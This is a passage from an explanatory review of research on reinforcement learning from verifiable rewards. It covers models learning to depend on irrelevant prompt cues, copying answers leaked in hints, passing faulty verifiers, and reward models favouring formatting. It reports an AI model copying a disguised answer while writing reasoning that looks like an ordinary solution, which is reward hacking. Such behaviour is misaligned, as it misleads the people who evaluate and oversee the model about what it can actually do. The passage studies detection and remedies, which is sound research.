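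To find out which one did, Yang and colleagues gave the trained model the same questions with and without the cue, choosing questions for which the tool is no help. Their measure is

ΔTool = (tool-call rate with the cue) − (tool-call rate without the cue)

These are the rates of web searches on mathematics problems, in percent. GSM8K was not part of the training.

| Cue in training | DeepMath, without → with cue | ΔTool | GSM8K, without → with cue | ΔTool |
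|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7 → 22.6 | +19.9 | 0.9 → 40.1 | +39.2 |
| [REFERENCE] | 1.8 → 9.5 | +7.7 | 1.2 → 21.3 | +20.1 |
| Answer-tag instruction | 1.7 → 23.4 | +21.7 | 0.0 → 9.5 | +9.5 |

ΔTool never exceeded 1.8 points in either control, the starting model or a copy trained on the same questions without any cue, so the dependence came from training with the cue. Each cue had only one training run, but most of these effects are far too large to be chance.

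The unnecessary searches often did little harm. The web-index label raised the search rate on GSM8K by 39 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so scoring only the answers would not have revealed the problem. The answer-tag instruction did more damage, lowering the trained model's GSM8K accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%. The copy trained without a cue scored 89.2% with or without the instruction.

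### Why the programming cues failed

Contrary to expectation, the programming cues had little effect on how often the model ran Python on factual questions. The notebook header lowered the rate of Python calls by 0.3 points on both Natural Questions and 2Wiki, a set of factual questions the model hadn't been trained on. The [CODE] tag raised the rate by 0.7 points on Natural Questions and 3.8 on 2Wiki, compared with 0.0 and 2.4 in the copy trained without a cue.

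Training with the script line added almost nothing to its effect on Python calls. In the model trained with it, the line raised Python calls by 5.2 points on Natural Questions and 4.6 on 2Wiki. In the copy trained without a cue, it raised them by 4.1 and 5.3 points. The starting model was already slightly more likely to run Python after seeing the line, with an increase of more than 3 points.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the model learned each task. Accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%. If running Python didn't help the model earn rewards, training would have done little to link a cue to running Python.

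They then swapped the cues, putting programming cues on the factual questions. The model did learn to answer these questions, but its web searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points. Learning the task well therefore wasn't enough, and the researchers conclude that the cue's meaning also has to suit the tool. The answer-tag instruction fits this conclusion less well because it doesn't mention searching, though they point out that its format is common in systems that answer from search results. It was also a full instruction at the end of the prompt, while the other cues came at the beginning, and these differences may have mattered as much as its meaning.

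The explanation based on competence is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between two tasks that also differ in subject and tool. A more convincing test would be to train the model on mathematics until using Python began to help, and then test the notebook header again.

The cue had a larger effect when it predicted the tool more reliably. ΔTool on DeepMath was 21.7 points when all the practice questions with the answer-tag instruction were factual, 12.1 when 90% were, 11.7 at 80%, and zero at 70%. Each level was run only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

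As a remedy, the researchers had GPT-5 Nano judge whether each tool call was necessary, and they changed the reward to

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

After training with this reward, ΔTool was at most 0.2 points on DeepMath and 0.3 on GSM8K. Accuracy on GSM8K with the cue present was about 92%, compared with 82% to 86% without the penalty. The published results for this reward cover only mathematics problems. A model that had stopped searching altogether would score just as well on these problems, so evaluating the reward also requires the search rate on factual questions.

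### The same cue, shuffled

Adding a predictive cue to training changes the prompts and also gives the model information it can use. To separate these effects, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, trained one copy of a model with a predictive cue and another with the same cue shuffled at random. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, rated image quality, and GRPO rewarded ratings close to the average human rating.

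Each cue had two versions. During the first copy's training, one version appeared with high-quality images and the other with low-quality images about 90% of the time. Afterwards, the researchers showed each model the same images with both versions of the cue, and the model rated them from 1 to 5. The table gives the difference between each model's average ratings for the two versions.

| Cue | Starting model | Trained with predictive cue | Trained with shuffled cue |
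|---|---|---|---|
| The letter A or B | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| A neutral sentence, repeated eight times or given once | −0.03 | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| "Good-quality" or "bad-quality" source | 0.24 | 1.36 | 0.01 |
| Preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50 | 0.82 | 1.37 | 0.01 |

Reinforcement learning taught the model to use every cue that predicted the human rating, even the meaningless ones. The preliminary rating strongly influenced the starting model, but training with shuffled ratings removed almost all of that influence. Whether training added or removed a cue's influence depended on the training data, since the images, the algorithm and the settings were the same.

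The predictive cue also made the model look better than it was. With the repeated sentence, the rank correlation between its ratings and the human ones was 0.891 when the cue matched the training pattern and 0.594 when Li and colleagues reversed the pattern. (A rank correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings give the same order, and 0 means no relation.) The copy trained with the shuffled cue scored about 0.82 in both cases, so the model that relied on the cue would have scored higher on a test set with the same bias as the training set.

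A meaningless cue worked here, but the mismatched programming cues barely affected the tool-using model. That may be because the repeated sentence helped the model earn rewards it couldn't earn from the image alone. A factual question already shows that a search would help, so a tag adds little.

### Hints that give away the answer

Some cues contain the answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, disguised the correct answer to each mathematics problem as the problem's ID number. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on these prompts copied the number, and it failed when the researchers removed or replaced that number. Its written reasoning often looked like an ordinary solution.

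Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, built on this with three settings:

- In the explicit setting, the prompt states that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain value, which is the correct one. The researchers did no training here, so this setting tests the models as their developers released them.
- In the implicit setting, they trained models with GRPO on prompts that contained the answer without comment. In mathematics it appeared as the problem's number.
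- In the biased-reward setting, the prompts were normal but the verifier was faulty. In mathematics it also accepted any number divisible by 5, and in programming any answer containing a 2.

In the first two settings, an answer counts as a shortcut if the model is right with the hint and wrong without it. In the third, a shortcut is an answer that passes the faulty verifier but fails the correct one, much like the two checks on the train puzzles.

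In one example from the third setting, the model had to find the constant term of (1 + *x*²)(1 − 1/*x*)⁶. It correctly found the two contributions, 1 and 15, but gave 15 as their sum. The right answer is 16, which isn't divisible by 5.

An example from the implicit setting is harder to classify. Of 93 students, 70 take mathematics and 54 take a foreign language, everyone takes at least one, and the question is how many take only mathematics. With the hint, the model calculated 39 and answered 39. Without it, the model calculated 39 again but switched to 28, citing "typical problem constraints and options". The definition counts the hinted answer as a shortcut, even though the model calculated it both times. Training seems to have made the model less likely to keep an answer it has calculated.

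The definition can also label a model as taking a shortcut by chance. A model that ignores the hint and has a 50% chance of solving a problem will be right with the hint and wrong without it a quarter of the time. The definition also misses cases where a model copies the hint on a problem it could have solved. Wang and colleagues' use of a wrong hint is stricter, because a model seldom arrives at one particular wrong number by accident.

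### Measuring early confidence

A tester can only remove a cue that they know about. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of shortcuts that doesn't require finding the cue. They cut the model's reasoning off after each step, made it start its final answer, and looked at the probabilities it gave to the next token. If token *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the model's confidence at that point is

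*C* = Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

*C* is 0 when the model gives one next token a probability of 1, and about −0.69 when it gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. The score is the area under the curve of *C* over the whole reasoning. *C* should rise gradually if the model works the answer out, but should be high from the start if the model copies it.

The researchers used three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to test how well this score separates shortcuts from faithful answers. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful answer. Guessing would give 0.5.

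| Setting | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's hint | 0.78–0.83 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Unexplained answer in the prompt | 0.86–0.94 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Faulty verifier | 0.90–0.95 | 0.70–0.77 |

After training on a planted loophole, detection works well for mathematics and much less well for programming. The formula uses only the first token of the answer, which may be a single digit or an opening bracket, so it captures less of a long answer. A similar method by Wang and colleagues samples several answers at each cut. It did slightly better on mathematics with the unexplained answer, but took more than ten times as long.

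A model may be confident early because of a hint, but also because the problem is easy or because it has memorized the answer. A high score is a reason to look more closely at an answer, but the tester still has to change the prompt to find out what the model relied on.

### Cues that nobody planted

Experiments with planted cues show that RLVR can teach a model to depend on an irrelevant feature, because the researchers control what the cue predicts and can compare the model with a copy trained without the cue. But the cues they choose predict the rewarded behaviour in 80%, 90% or all of the examples, and such strong correlations may be rare in ordinary training data. The experiments therefore can't show how often ordinary training produces this dependence.

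In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) tested whether models learn a shortcut from the way answer options were written in a public dataset, GooseReason-0.7M. In its multiple-choice questions, the correct option is original text from a real document, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A classifier that saw only surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, could barely tell correct options from wrong ones (AUROC 0.562). Xin trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B on the original data and another on a version with every option reworded, and found no sign that the copy trained on the original data relied more on the difference between original and model-written text.

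This is weak evidence that such a cue is harmless. After 60 updates, the two copies scored 28.3% and 29.9% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. If a model comes to depend on cues only in tasks it has learned, as Yang and colleagues suggest, neither copy should depend on the cue yet. The test was also flawed, because the wrong option that was meant to look authentic was the original machine-written one. A learned preference for human text would not lead a model to choose it.

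Tests of finished models show that many follow cues. In *Lie to Me* (2026), adding a hint made 12 reasoning models switch to the hinted option in 20.2% to 44.6% of cases, depending on the model. Without results for the models before reinforcement learning, these figures don't show whether the training raised or lowered the rate. Some of the hints also resemble advice, and giving weight to an expert's opinion isn't always a mistake. Repeating a neutral sentence eight times is a cleaner test because the repetition could never be evidence for an answer.

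### Cues that enter through the reward

No program can check the answer in open-ended writing, so developers often use a reward model trained on human preferences to score answers. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with headings or a confident tone, the language model can learn through reinforcement learning to write that way even without a cue in the prompt.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models by changing how an answer looks. It starts with two answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. The margin *m* is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. Simple rules then remove the preferred answer's formatting, cut its repetition, shorten it, or make its tone more neutral, and the reward model scores it again to give a new margin *m*′. The shift is |*m* − *m*′|, and the preference has flipped if *m*′ is below zero.

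Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the other scores 1.4, a margin of 0.6. Removing the preferred answer's headings and bullet points, without changing its content, lowers its score to 1.2. The margin falls by 0.8 to −0.2, which reverses the preference.

Liu and colleagues use this measure during training. The sensitivity *s* of a pair is its average shift plus a penalty for flips, and the pair's weight in training is

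*w* = max(0.1, 1 − *s*)

In the example, the weight would fall to 0.2 or less. The reward model therefore learns less from pairs that it currently scores by appearance. The researchers recalculate the weights throughout training. When they calculated them only once, before training, the resulting reward model was worse than one trained the ordinary way.

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers. On hard pairs, where surface cues are a poor guide, the new method raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model trained from Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one trained from Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on easy pairs hardly changed. Random guessing would score 50%, so with ordinary training the 4B model picked the worse answer in most hard pairs, and the new method only raised it to chance.

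A large shift can be justified, since headings can make an answer easier to use and shortening can remove something useful. For ordinary text, the rules accept an edit that keeps as little as 55% of the wording. To check whether a shift is justified, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also asks people to compare the altered answers, and measures how often the reward model disagrees with the majority.

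It's also hard to guess what a reward model favours. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to propose explanations for a reward model's scores. They tested each explanation by adding the supposedly rewarded behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Even after training, fewer than half of the explanations correctly predicted both changes in score.

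None of these three studies trained a language model with the reward models it tested. They show that the reward favors surface features, a preference that a language model could learn through reinforcement learning, but they don't measure how much of it the model would learn.
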